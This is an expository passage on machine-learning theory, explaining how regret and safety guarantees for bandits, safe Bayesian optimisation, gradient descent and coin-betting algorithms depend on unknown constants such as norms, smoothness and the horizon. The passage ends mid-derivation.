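# Provable Safety Guarantees That Depend on Unknown Constants

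## What a provable guarantee takes as given

A provable guarantee is a theorem that an algorithm meets a stated standard whenever certain assumptions hold. In machine learning, the standard may be a limit on accumulated loss, a rate at which an optimiser approaches the best solution, or a limit on the chance that a robot tries a damaging setting. The assumptions usually contain constants, such as how widely observations scatter, how steeply a function can change, or how far the best solution lies from the starting point. A proof can take these constants as given, but whoever runs the algorithm has to find values for them, and nobody has a reliable way to do this for several of the most common ones.

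### A number typed in before the first round

The linear bandit, a model of repeated choice, is a small example. In each round, a learner picks one option from a set. A vector x of length at most 1 describes each option, and the reward is the inner product of x with a hidden vector θ*, plus noise. The best-known algorithm is OFUL ("optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits"), which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published in 2011. OFUL estimates θ* from past rewards, draws an ellipsoid around the estimate that should contain θ*, and picks the option with the highest predicted reward under the most favourable vector in the ellipsoid.

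Before any of this starts, the user types in a number S. The radius of the ellipsoid is

R·√(log(det V / (det(λI)·δ²))) + √λ·S,

where R measures the noise, V is a matrix that summarises the options tried so far, λ is the weight of a term that keeps the estimate stable, and δ is the failure probability the user will accept. The theorem on OFUL promises low losses with probability at least 1 − δ, on the condition that S is at least ‖θ*‖, the length (or norm) of the hidden vector.

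Gales, Sethuraman and Jun (2022), in *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits*, ran OFUL with S = 1 on a problem where the norm was about 100. One of the two options had a constant average reward of 1. The other's average reward started near zero, grew by half each round, passed 1 in round 46 and levelled off at 5. OFUL kept choosing the first option, and its losses grew almost in proportion to time until the test ended at round 100. The formula gives a radius of about 4.6 at 99 per cent confidence after fifty plays of the first option. The second option's vector has length 0.05 by then, so no parameter vector in the ellipsoid gives it a reward above about 0.23, although its actual average reward is 5. OFUL therefore does not choose it and never collects the data that would correct the error.

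Papers on bandit algorithms commonly assume bounds of this sort. *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits* (2025) lists work from 2002 to 2023 that assumes a known or fairly tight bound on the norm, across several families of algorithm.

### The basic quantities

Theorists measure the learner's losses by *regret*: its total loss minus the total loss of a fixed alternative over the same rounds. The alternative is the *comparator*, usually written u, and the number of rounds is the *horizon*, T. If x_t is the learner's choice in round t and ℓ_t is the loss function of that round, then

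Regret_T(u) = Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u).

In the bandit example, the alternative is to always take the option with the highest true average. The usual goal is regret that grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

Some algorithms reach that goal without needing any constant as input. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) opens with a game in which the player guesses a number between 0 and 1 in each round and incurs a loss equal to the squared error. Guessing the average of all past numbers keeps regret over T rounds below 4 + 4 ln T, even if an opponent picks the numbers. For a thousand rounds, that bound is about 0.03 per round.

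Most problems require more tools and more constants. The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function is the largest rate at which it can change. If the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most L·d. For a loss function, L is also the maximum length of its gradients. The *noise level* bounds how widely observations scatter around their mean. A *confidence set*, such as the ellipsoid in OFUL, is computed from data and contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability. The *step size*, η, is how far an algorithm moves in response to each new gradient.

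### Online gradient descent and its best step size

The standard algorithm with a step size is online gradient descent. It starts at the origin, and after each round it moves against the gradient g_t of the latest loss: x_{t+1} = x_t − η·g_t. Its guarantee takes a few lines to prove. Expanding the squared distance to the comparator after one step gives

‖x_{t+1} − u‖² = ‖x_t − u‖² − 2η⟨g_t, x_t − u⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².

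For convex losses the inner product ⟨g_t, x_t − u⟩ is at least ℓ_t(x_t) − ℓ_t(u), the regret of that single round. Rearrange, divide by 2η and add up all the rounds. The distances cancel in pairs, apart from the first and the last, and the last only helps. If every gradient has norm at most 1, what remains is the bound that Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Parameter-Free Convex Learning through Coin Betting*, take as their starting point:

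Regret_T(u) ≤ ‖u‖²/(2η) + ηT/2.

The first term accounts for the regret from moving slowly towards a distant comparator, and the second for the regret from overreacting to each gradient. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = ‖u‖/√T, which makes the two terms equal and the bound ‖u‖√T. For a comparator at distance 5 and 10,000 rounds, the best step size is 0.05 and the regret is at most 500.

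That step size depends on two numbers that are generally unknown when the algorithm starts, the horizon and the distance ‖u‖. The horizon can sometimes be chosen, but a stream of data may also stop without notice. The distance is harder to know, because the comparator of most interest is the best fixed choice in hindsight, which depends on future losses. The step size also relies on the gradients being bounded by 1. Without that bound, the best step size is ‖u‖ divided by the square root of the sum of the squared gradient norms, and the gradients depend on the path the algorithm takes and so on η itself. Orabona calls knowing all this in advance "clearly impossible". An opponent could also look at the step size first and then choose losses that make it wrong.

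### Where a constant can sit

S in OFUL and ‖u‖ in the tuned step size are *constants in the input*. The algorithm cannot run until someone supplies a value.

Other constants appear only in the theorem. For online gradient descent with a step size that shrinks as 1/√t, on a set of diameter D and with gradients of norm at most L, Orabona's general theorem gives regret of at most (D²/2 + L²)√T. D and L appear in this bound, but the algorithm uses neither. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the same is true of Zinkevich's original 2003 theorem. In the guessing game, if the numbers range from 0 to M, the player can still guess the past average without knowing M, and the regret bound becomes M² times as large. Here M is a *constant in the bound*, which the algorithm doesn't need but which must be known to calculate the guaranteed level.

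An *enforced constant* is a bound that holds because of what the algorithm does. The usual version of online gradient descent ends each step with a projection, which replaces the new point with the nearest point in a chosen set. If that set has diameter D, the learner is never further than D from any comparator in it, whatever the losses are. The guarantee does not cover comparators outside the set.

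Much of the research on unknown constants consists of moving a constant from the input to the bound, which is real progress. For the linear bandit, Gales and colleagues built a variant called NAOFUL that does not take S as an input. It replaces the term √λ·S in the radius with R√d, where d is the dimension, and shrinks λ as the rounds go by. Once √λ·‖θ*‖ falls below R√d, as it eventually does, the ellipsoid is valid with high probability. When that happens depends on the norm and on how fast λ shrinks. If the norm is 100, this guarantee starts at round 10,000 when λ shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and at round 100 when it shrinks in proportion to 1/t². Both versions nevertheless kept regret low in the 100-round test in which OFUL failed.

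This is a good outcome for a news recommender, because the operator can monitor the clicks and the average shortfall eventually vanishes whatever the norm is. Safety requirements, however, tend to demand that the chance of damage stay below a threshold, such as one per cent, from the first trial. A bound that contains an unknown factor cannot be compared with such a threshold. If a machine relied on NAOFUL's ellipsoid to rule out dangerous actions, its operator could not tell in round 50 whether the ellipsoid was valid yet, and the damage might be done before it was.

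In statistical learning theory, *empirical* bounds avoid this problem because a user can compute them from the data, whereas *oracle* bounds contain unknown quantities (Alquier, 2021, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*). The paper's simplest empirical bound concerns a choice among M predictors using n independent examples, with losses between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 − ε, the true error of every predictor is at most its error on the examples plus C·√(log(M/ε)/(2n)). With a thousand predictors, ten thousand examples and ε = 0.01, the added term is 0.024 for a loss that counts mistakes. An observed error rate of 9.6 per cent therefore certifies a true rate of at most 12 per cent. The user knows every number in the formula, including C, which is 1 for this loss. The bound still assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which the user cannot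 check with the formula.

### Losing performance and losing the theorem

A *misstated constant* is an input that differs from the true value, and the damage it does varies considerably. The gradient descent bound above holds for every positive η, so a step size ten times too large or too small only makes the bound about five times worse.

Whether a guarantee still holds after a wrong guess can depend on how the theorem is worded. Orabona and Pál also consider a user who guesses a distance D and sets η = D/√T. Regret is then at most D√T against every comparator with ‖u‖ ≤ D. If the best comparator lies further out, the longer formula containing ‖u‖ still applies to it, but the D√T bound is not guaranteed, so a user who reported only that bound would be reporting an unproven number.

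With confidence sets the loss is more serious, because everything downstream relies on the set containing the truth. Safe Bayesian optimisation is the standard case. A program tunes, say, the settings of a robot controller by trial, and must never try a setting whose unknown performance f(x) falls below a threshold. It relies on Gaussian process regression, a method that returns for each setting x an estimate μ_t(x) and an uncertainty σ_t(x). Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the known bounds, all of which have the form

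|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t·σ_t(x) for all x and t, with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the sharpest version given, β_t is the sum of two terms. One grows with the noise level R and the logarithm of 1/δ. The other is the RKHS norm of f, which measures how rough the function is relative to a chosen kernel (a similarity measure between inputs). Nobody knows that norm, so the user enters an upper bound B in its place.

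Raising B widens the interval at every x, so each set contains all the sets that a smaller B would have produced. If the true norm gives a set that covers f with the stated probability, any larger value does as well. With a smaller value, f may fall outside the set, and the theorem no longer guarantees coverage. Only an underestimate of the norm can therefore void the guarantee. *PACSBO* (2024), which proposes estimating the norm from data, notes that too high a bound may make the algorithm overly conservative, while too low a bound may lead to unsafe exploration. When Fiedler and colleagues set B to a quarter of the true norm, 13 per cent of runs broke the safety limit, compared with the 1 per cent that δ allowed.

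Choosing a very large value guards against understating the constant, but the harm from overstating it depends on how the algorithm uses its confidence set. In safe exploration, an algorithm with very wide intervals can certify almost no new settings as safe, so the search gets stuck near its starting point. In bandit problems, an optimistic algorithm with too wide a set tries more options than it should, but the effect on regret can be small. For OFUL, with λ tuned to S, the regret bound grows only logarithmically in S.

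The algorithm's design also determines which constants the guarantee depends on. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant, LoSBO, whose guarantee depends on E, a ceiling on the measurement error, and L, a bound on the Lipschitz constant. It certifies a new setting x' only if y − E − L·d(x, x') stays above the threshold, where y is a measurement at a nearby setting x and d(x, x') is the distance between the two. The factor β_t still guides the search, but any positive value preserves safety, so users can adjust it freely and a poor choice only slows the search.

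### Unverifiable conditions

The value of such a transfer depends on which constants a user can vouch for. *Towards Fully Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines two grades of freedom from a constant X. A method is *partially* parameter-free if it does not take X as an input but some input must still satisfy an *unverifiable condition* related to X, such as being smaller than X. It is *fully* parameter-free if no input has to satisfy such a condition. The paper's example of the partial grade is U-DoG, a leading method for convex problems, which needs a number no larger than the distance from the starting point to the optimum. Smaller values are safer, so a cautious user enters a tiny one. The definitions leave the horizon and the confidence level as ordinary inputs, which seems fair when the user decides how long to run and how much risk to accept.

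A condition is unverifiable when the user's data cannot confirm it. An RKHS norm depends on the whole function, but a user sees the function at only finitely many points. Even without noise, the smoothest function through those points has a norm no larger than the true function's, so finite data in general yield only an underestimate, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains. A user can therefore learn from measurements that B is too small, but cannot confirm that it is large enough without a further assumption.

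*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of ways to certify systems from data, describes guarantees that allow no constraint violations and depend on a Lipschitz constant. Mild conditions ensure that a finite constant exists on a closed and bounded domain, but knowing that it exists does not help much, because a user needs a numerical value to apply them.

Outside knowledge can sometimes supply the constant. When Orabona and Pál tested their algorithm, they scaled every input vector to length 1 and used the absolute error as the loss, which ensures a gradient bound of 1. An engineer may have good grounds for a limit on how fast a machine's response changes, or on the error of a sensor. For RKHS norms, this appears impossible at present. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports no known way to derive a bound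 from typical engineering knowledge. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that, because the norm bound B is so hard to set, the algorithm has no formal safety guarantee for any fixed value of B. The theorem is still true as a conditional, but the user cannot establish that its condition holds.

A Lipschitz constant can be estimated from samples, but Fiedler and colleagues reject this approach for hard safety requirements because each sample requires querying the real system, and that query has to be safe before the estimate is available. They want safety to rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and relate to their knowledge of their field, and they leave it to the user to judge which assumptions qualify.

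## Step sizes set from the wrong distance, smoothness or horizon

For gradients of norm at most 1, the gradient descent bound ‖u‖²/(2η) + ηT/2 is lowest at η = ‖u‖/√T, so the user has to guess the distance ‖u‖. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 rounds and the best comparator lies at distance 10. The correct step size is 0.1, which gives a bound of 1,000. A user who guesses a distance of 1 sets η = 0.01, and the bound rises to 5,000 + 50 = 5,050. A guess of 100 gives η = 1 and a bound of 50 + 5,000, also 5,050.

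### The loss factor for a wrong distance

If the guess is c times the true distance, the first term of the bound shrinks by a factor of c and the second grows by the same factor. Each term made up half of the tuned bound, so the whole bound grows by a factor of

(c + 1/c)/2.

A guess that is too high or too low by a factor of 2 raises the bound by 25 per cent, and one that is off by a factor of 100 multiplies the bound by about 50. At a factor of 200, the bound in this example reaches 100,000, which is no better than the bound for a learner that never leaves the origin.

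Errors in the other constants act through the same ratio. If gradients can have norm up to G, the tuned step size is ‖u‖/(G√T), so a tenfold error in G loosens the bound as much as a tenfold error in the distance. Two errors can cancel or multiply. The horizon T enters through its square root, so the same relative error in T has a smaller effect. If a run planned for 10,000 rounds stops after 100, its bound is also 5.05 times the tuned one.

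These losses can occur. For the small step, let the loss in every round be |x − 10|. A learner with η = 0.01 needs 1,000 rounds to cover the distance of 10 and loses 5 per round on average, about 5,000 in total. *Learning Rate Annealing Improves Tuning Robustness in Stochastic Optimization* (Attia and Koren, 2025) gives an example for the large step, with the loss |x|. A learner with η = 1 that starts at 0.75 alternates between 0.75 and −0.25 until the run ends. It loses 0.5 per round on average, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The usual remedy is to output an average of all the points visited, which here is 0.25. Attia and Koren prove that no fixed set of averaging weights removes the linear growth in c.

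Carmon and Hinder (2022) point out in *Making SGD Parameter-Free* that the ideal step size can't be computed even after the run, because the distance to the optimum is still unknown even though the gradients have been recorded. In practice, people try a grid of step sizes and keep the one that does best on held-out data. If the grid covers the right range and its values are spaced by a factor of 10, one of them is within a factor of √10 of the best step size, which limits the loss factor to 1.74.

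However, a grid search requires repeated runs. Orabona stresses that an online learner has a single stream of data and cannot replay it. Attia and Koren note that developers of the largest models often give up systematic tuning because each run takes days or weeks. Guarantees for grid search are also surprisingly hard to prove. According to Carmon and Hinder, the candidate solutions may lie arbitrarily far apart, so there is no clear bound on the error in comparing them. Coin-betting algorithms avoid the guess, but their guarantees are weaker by a logarithmic factor.

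### When the smoothness constant is wrong

The loss factor above relies on a gradient bound that holds everywhere. The function x² has no such bound, since its slope keeps growing with distance from the minimum. For functions like this, theorists use the *smoothness constant* H, the largest rate at which the gradient can change, and normally require an initial step size below 2/H. A user who doesn't know H cannot check that requirement, and breaking it can be far worse than losing a factor of 5.

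The gradient of f(x) = Hx²/2 is Hx, so step t of gradient descent with step size η/√t multiplies x by 1 − ηH/√t. If ηH = 20, the first multiplier is −19 and the second is about −13, so x jumps across the minimum each time and lands much further away on the other side. The multiplier's absolute value is above 1 while 20/√t exceeds 2, so every step before t = 100 enlarges the error. The error grows to about 1.6 billion times its initial size after ten steps and about 5 × 10³² times after 99. If η were one tenth as large, the error would never grow.

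*Two Sides of One Coin* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses this step size for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same update to noisy gradients of one fixed function. The function need not be convex, so the aim is only to find a point where the gradient is small. The paper proves that SGD finds such a point for any positive η, with the typical gradient norm shrinking at the rate T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on that rate under these assumptions.

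The constant in front of the rate is another matter. Let A be the initial gap between the function value and its minimum, plus a noise term that grows with log T. If η is at most 1/H, the average squared gradient norm over T steps is at most 2A/(η√T). If η is larger, the bound is about

3.2·H·A·(4e)^τ/√T, where τ is η²H² − 1, rounded up.

The exponential factor is about 1,300 when ηH = 2, about 200 million when ηH = 3, and more than 400 digits long when ηH = 20.

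A bound this large might only reflect a loose proof, so Yang and colleagues also construct a function on which the damage occurs even with exact gradients. The quadratic alone would not have been enough, because at t = 400 its multiplier is 1 − 20/20 = 0 and the algorithm lands exactly on the minimum. Their function starts with a steep valley, where each step takes the algorithm higher, and then leaves it at the top of a very flat valley. By then the step size is small, and the gradient shrinks only at a rate of T^(−1/4). For ηH = 20, the function value climbs to nearly 4 × 10²⁹ times the initial gap. The lower and upper bounds are still far apart, but at either one the algorithm would take too long to recover for anyone to wait.

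Decaying the step size faster shortens the period of growth. With a step size of η/t^α, for α between 1/2 and 1, the exponent scales as (ηH)^(1/α), and the gradient norm shrinks as T^(−(1−α)/2). Raising α from 1/2 to 3/4 reduces the exponent's scale from 400 to about 54 when ηH = 20, but it also slows the gradient norm's decrease from T^(−1/4) to T^(−1/8).

In order notation, which leaves out constants, untuned SGD and tuned SGD have almost the same guarantee. Many analyses assume that gradients never exceed some G, which turns the exponential factor into a polynomial in G. Yang and colleagues show that G can still contain an exponential factor, because the largest gradient along the path can be exponentially large.

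### Step sizes that respond to gradients

In the quadratic example, the error grows because each step is proportional to the gradient, which grows with the error. Adaptive methods avoid this by dividing by the sizes of the gradients they observe. With H = 20, η = 1 and a starting point of x = 3, plain gradient descent goes to −57 and then to about 749. *Normalised* gradient descent divides each gradient by its length, so step t covers a distance of η/√t, and x goes from 3 to 2 to 1.29. *AdaGrad-norm* divides η by the square root of the sum of all squared gradient norms so far, including the current one, and x goes from 3 to 2 to 1.45.

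Neither method can take a step longer than η, so an overshoot adds a limited amount to the error and cannot multiply it. A large gradient also stays in AdaGrad-norm's denominator permanently, which shortens every later step. Yang and colleagues prove bounds for both methods in which H appears only as a polynomial factor. For normalised gradient descent without noise, for example, the average gradient norm is at most 3(Δ/η + Hη·log T)/√T, where Δ is the initial gap in function value. The user still has to choose η, but the guarantee holds for any positive value, and a bad choice weakens it only moderately.

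Adaptive methods differ in how well they handle noisy gradients. Suppose the true gradient is 1, but the observed gradient is −1 two times out of three and 5 otherwise. The observations correctly average 1. After normalisation they become −1 and +1, which average −1/3, so the method moves uphill on average. Yang and colleagues prove that normalised SGD can fail to converge under any bounded sequence of step sizes. Momentum, which averages the gradients before normalising them, restores the T^(−1/4) rate.

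AdaGrad-norm needs no such repair, and with the same settings it reaches the faster T^(−1/2) rate when there is no noise. AMSGrad-norm, a relative of the Adam optimiser, divides by the largest averaged gradient norm so far. It avoids the exponential factor when gradients are exact, but rare large noise values can keep raising that maximum, which can make convergence arbitrarily slow. Being adaptive is therefore not enough for a method to tolerate an unknown smoothness constant, and the proof must also cover the kind of noise the user expects.

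### Schedules that decay to zero

Many practitioners use *annealed* schedules, which start with a step size η and lower it to zero by the last step. In linear decay, the step size at step t is η(1 − (t−1)/T), and cosine annealing follows half a cosine wave from η down to zero. Attia and Koren show that such schedules reduce the effect of a step size that is too large. Their results are for SGD on a convex function over a set of diameter D, with noisy gradients whose mean square is at most G². Let ρ ≥ 1 be the factor by which η exceeds the tuned value. With a fixed step size, the error bound grows in proportion to ρ. It grows as ρ^(1/(2p+1)) with polynomial decay of degree p, which is ρ^(1/3) for linear decay, and as ρ^(1/5) with cosine annealing.

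The proof treats the last part of a run as its own run of SGD, with a later starting point and smaller steps. If η is ten times too large under linear decay, the step size in the last 21.5 per cent of the run is at most 2.15 times the tuned value. The analysis can ignore everything before that point because the algorithm is still inside a set of diameter D. A later starting point gives smaller steps but leaves fewer of them, and the best balance between the two makes the guarantee worse by a total factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing where this point lies, because the guarantee is for the final iterate and not an average over a chosen part of the run.

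The annealed guarantees start from larger constants, so comparing the exponents alone is not enough. The table gives the error bound as a multiple of DG/√T, ignoring lower-order terms. The cosine column uses a constant that Attia and Koren obtained by evaluating their bound numerically.

| Overestimate ρ | Fixed step size | Linear decay | Cosine annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
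| 100 | 50 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 19.9 |

Under these bounds, cosine annealing becomes better than a fixed step size when the overestimate reaches a factor of about 18, and linear decay does so at about 23. A higher degree p lowers the exponent further, but the tuned bound grows as √p.

The experiments show the same pattern. Attia and Koren trained models over grids of step sizes, from fine to coarse, and recorded the best model's result on each grid. In a synthetic logistic regression, a grid spacing of about 100 raised the test loss by 0.08 for a fixed step size with averaging, by 0.014 for linear decay and by 0.01 for cosine annealing. For a CIFAR-10 image classifier, a spacing of about 22 raised the error rate by 0.61 points with a fixed step size, and by 0.35 and 0.3 points with the two annealed schedules. On fine grids the schedules performed about equally. The classifier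 is a neural network, so the convex theory doesn't strictly apply, and the predicted differences between decay rates did not appear in its results.

The theorem covers only step sizes that are set too large. Annealing makes a step size that starts too small even smaller. Smoothness also limits the benefit, because steps taken while the step size exceeds 1/(2H) do not count towards the guarantee. If the step size exceeds that threshold for 90 per cent of the run, the loss factor is at least of order 10. Finally, a schedule that reaches zero at step T requires knowing T, which is another unknown. Attia and Koren show that, at infinitely many steps, the 1/√t schedule, which does not need T, has the same linear dependence on ρ as a fixed step size.

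### Restarting when the horizon is unknown

If the horizon T is unknown, a fixed step size eventually fails. With η = 0.1, the term ηT/2 adds 0.05 to the regret bound every round, so the bound on the average regret never falls below 0.05. An algorithm is *anytime* if its guarantee holds at every round without T as an input. The standard way to make a fixed-horizon algorithm anytime is the *doubling trick*, which *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) traces to work by Auer and colleagues in 1995.

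The user first runs the algorithm with a horizon of 1. When that run ends, the user discards everything the algorithm has learned and restarts it with a horizon of 2, then 4, then 8, until the data stop. Suppose the algorithm has regret of at most C√T for a known horizon T. The stage of length 2^k begins in round 2^k, so if the data stop during that stage, T is at least 2^k. Adding up the bounds for all the stages gives

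C·(1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2^k)) ≤ C·√2/(√2 − 1)·√(2^k) ≤ 3.42·C√T.

The exact factor, √2/(√2 − 1), is about 3.41. The example with distance 10 and 10,000 rounds has 14 stages and a bound of about 3,070, compared with 1,000 when the horizon is known. Every restart sends the learner back to the origin, so it must cover the distance of 10 again.

Multiplying the horizon by 2.62 at each restart, instead of by 2, lowers the factor slightly, to 3.33. The factor is also smaller when the original regret grows faster, because the last stage then makes up a larger share of the total. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) derives a factor of 2.71 for an algorithm with regret of order T^(2/3).

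An algorithm can often avoid restarts by letting its step size shrink as 1/√t. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) compares the two approaches for EXP3, a bandit algorithm for rewards that an opponent may choose. With K options and a known horizon T, the regret bound is 1.41·√(KT ln K). When the horizon is unknown, the constant rises to 4.83 with doubling and to 2 with a shrinking step size. Restarts also tend to do badly in practice. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which most other methods beat the doubling trick, and reports similar results from its own tests.

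Stages of doubling length also help when other constants are unknown. *Projection-Free Multi-level Algorithms for Stochastic Constrained Compositional Optimization* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to minimise nested functions, where the output of one noisy function is the input of the next. The basic method needs problem constants to set its parameters. In the staged version, stage s lasts 2^(s−1) steps, and its step size is the stage's length to the power −2/3, which requires no problem constants. Each stage starts from the previous stage's output, so it keeps the progress that a full restart would lose. The staged method still reaches accuracy ε in order ε^(−3) steps, as with known constants.

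The exponential growth of untuned SGD cannot occur in this method because each new point is a weighted average of the current point and another point in a bounded convex set. The algorithm therefore never leaves the set, however poorly the step size suits the function. The smoothness and noise constants still affect the result as constants in the bound.

### The exact price with two experts

The factor of 3.41 is specific to one technique. The smallest possible penalty for not knowing the horizon is known exactly for a simple game with two experts. In each round, the learner assigns a probability to each expert, an opponent then assigns each expert a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner incurs the average of the two losses, weighted by the probabilities. The comparator is the better expert.

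For a known horizon, Thomas Cover showed in 1967 that the best achievable regret is √(T/(2π)), or about 0.399√T, for large T. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm that stays within 1.3 of this value. If the opponent can end the game at any time, *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best achievable regret at every round t is (γ/2)√t, or about 0.653√t, where γ is a constant of about 1.307 that also appears in the study of Brownian motion. Previously, the best coefficient of √t was known only to lie between 0.564 and 0.833.

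Not knowing the horizon multiplies the optimal regret by 1.64. Over 10,000 rounds, the optimal regret is about 40 with a known horizon and 65 without one. Applying the doubling trick to Cover's algorithm would give a bound of about 136. The optimal anytime algorithm never restarts. It sets its weights using the time t and the gap between the experts' total losses. The weights are equal when the gap is zero and shift towards the leader as the gap widens. Once the gap exceeds roughly 1.307√t, the leader gets all the weight.

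Harvey and colleagues show that a learner cannot avoid this extra regret by treating the early rounds as practice, because the opponent can force the same regret after any warm-up period. They conjecture, however, that the extra regret disappears as the number of experts n grows, with the optimal anytime regret approaching √(t·ln(n)/2), the optimum for a known horizon. These results concern a single unknown, and uncertainty about several constants at once can add much more regret.

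### Where doubling fails

Many bandit problems allow regret that grows only as log T, because each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution and the best option eventually stands out. Besson and Kaufmann prove that the doubling trick cannot preserve such a guarantee. A stage of length 2^i has regret proportional to log(2^i), which is i·log 2. These amounts grow slowly, so the early stages contribute a substantial share of the total, which is of order (log T)². The total is about 7 times log T for 10,000 rounds and nearly 10 times for a million. The result applies to any schedule that multiplies the horizon by a constant.

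A faster schedule solves this problem. If each horizon is the square of the previous one, as in 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, the logarithm of the horizon doubles at every stage, and the total regret is at most about 4 times the original bound. Such long stages are risky for square-root regret, because the data may stop soon after a stage begins, when the algorithm's settings suit a far longer run. In this case, Besson and Kaufmann's best upper bound for squared horizons grows in proportion to T, which is no guarantee. They suspect that this bound is loose, but they leave open whether one schedule can preserve both kinds of regret. In their simulations with nine options and 45,678 rounds, ordinary doubling performed worse, while a schedule that grew fast enough performed about as well as the algorithm with a known horizon.

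The problem is worse for a guarantee of constant regret against a trusted baseline, such as a standard medical treatment. If each stage may fall short of the baseline by up to 5 units, 14 stages may fall short by 70 in total. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, that avoids a fixed schedule. It observes the loss of every option after each round and uses a step size that shrinks as 1/√t. It also estimates the scale of its regret and doubles that estimate only when the observed losses exceed it. As long as the estimate stays low, the algorithm remains close to the baseline. Its regret is of order (log T)² against the baseline in every environment, and √T up to logarithmic factors against the best option.

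For opponents that react to the learner's choices, the proof also requires that, over any interval, the total effect of past play on the average losses grow no faster than the square root of the interval's length. This requirement compares the losses under all possible histories, but a user sees only one history, so the data cannot confirm that the condition holds.

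## Learning without knowing how far away the answer is

Restarts work for an unknown horizon because a learner can count rounds as they pass, but it cannot measure the distance ‖u‖ to the best comparator this way. A step size set for the wrong distance can make the regret bound hundreds of times larger than the tuned bound, ‖u‖√T. *Parameter-free* algorithms stay within a logarithmic factor of the tuned bound without taking ‖u‖ as an input. For regret, no algorithm can avoid this factor entirely without knowing ‖u‖.

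### Betting on gradients

The simplest parameter-free algorithm comes from gambling. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *From Coin Betting to Parameter-Free Online Learning*, consider a gambler who starts with a small sum ε and bets on a series of coins. Each coin c_t is a number between −1 and 1, and an opponent may choose it. Before seeing the coin, the gambler bets a fraction β_t of the current wealth, with a positive sign for heads and a negative sign for tails. Borrowing is not allowed, so β_t lies between −1 and 1. After the coin lands,

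Wealth_t = Wealth_{t−1}·(1 + β_t·c_t).

The gambler becomes a learner on the number line if the amount bet, β_t·Wealth_{t−1}, is the prediction x_t and the coin is the negative gradient, −g_t. A coin of +1 then means that a larger x would have reduced the loss.

The remaining choice is the fraction. If a coin lands heads with a known probability p, betting the fraction 2p − 1 maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, as John Kelly showed in 1956. An opponent's coins have no such probability, so the gambler uses an estimate that Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed in 1981: half a head plus the number of heads so far, divided by t. Substituting it for p gives the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) fraction,

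β_t = (c_1 + … + c_{t−1})/t.

The table follows this rule for the loss |x − 10| and a starting sum of 1.

| Round | Fraction bet | Prediction | Coin | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | +1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1.88 | +1 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 3.5 | +1 | 7.88 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 6.56 | +1 | 14.44 |
| 7 | 6/7 | 12.38 | −1 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 1.29 | +1 | 3.35 |

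As long as the coins land the same way, the prediction nearly doubles each round. It passes 10 in round 7, and if the minimum were at 1,000, it would get there in round 14. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 needed 1,000 rounds to reach 10 and would need 100,000 to reach 1,000. But the gambler loses most of the winnings when the prediction overshoots in round 7, and the next prediction drops back to 1.29.

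The same rule works in any number of dimensions. The prediction is Wealth_{t−1}/t times the sum of the past negative gradients. Gradient descent from the origin multiplies this sum by a fixed η, so Wealth_{t−1}/t acts as a step size that grows as long as the gradients keep pointing the same way.

### From wealth to regret

As in the proof for gradient descent, the regret against u is at most the sum of c_t·(u − x_t) over all rounds. The part containing x_t adds up to the gambler's total winnings, Wealth_T − ε. With S_T for the sum of the coins, this gives

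Regret_T(u) ≤ u·S_T − Wealth_T + ε.

After the first seven rounds in the table, S_T is 5 and the wealth is 2.06, so the regret against u = 10 is at most 50 − 2.06 + 1 = 48.94. This equals the learner's total loss in those rounds because a comparator at 10 has zero loss.

The term u·S_T is large when the comparator is far away and most coins have the same sign. But a long run of similar coins is also what makes the gambler rich. Suppose a betting strategy guarantees that Wealth_T is at least F(S_T), for some function F and any sequence of coins. Then

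Regret_T(u) ≤ max over S of [u·S − F(S)] + ε.

The maximum is the *Fenchel conjugate* of F at u, which depends on u but not on the coins. The gambler never uses u, which appears only in this last step of the proof, so a single run satisfies the bound for every comparator.

The KT strategy has a guarantee of this kind. If all coins are +1 or −1, its wealth depends only on how many of each there were, so six heads and one tail leave 2.06 in any order. After T rounds, the gambler also has at least 1/(2√T) of the wealth that the best fixed fraction in hindsight would have produced, or one part in 200 after 10,000 rounds. That sounds poor, but the best fixed fraction produces exponential growth when the coins lean one way, and a factor of 200 hardly matters against an exponential. F grows roughly like ε·exp(S²/(2T))/√T. The difference u·S − F(S) therefore peaks before S reaches about √(2T·ln(uT/ε)),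 and the regret is at most about u times that value. The exact statement is

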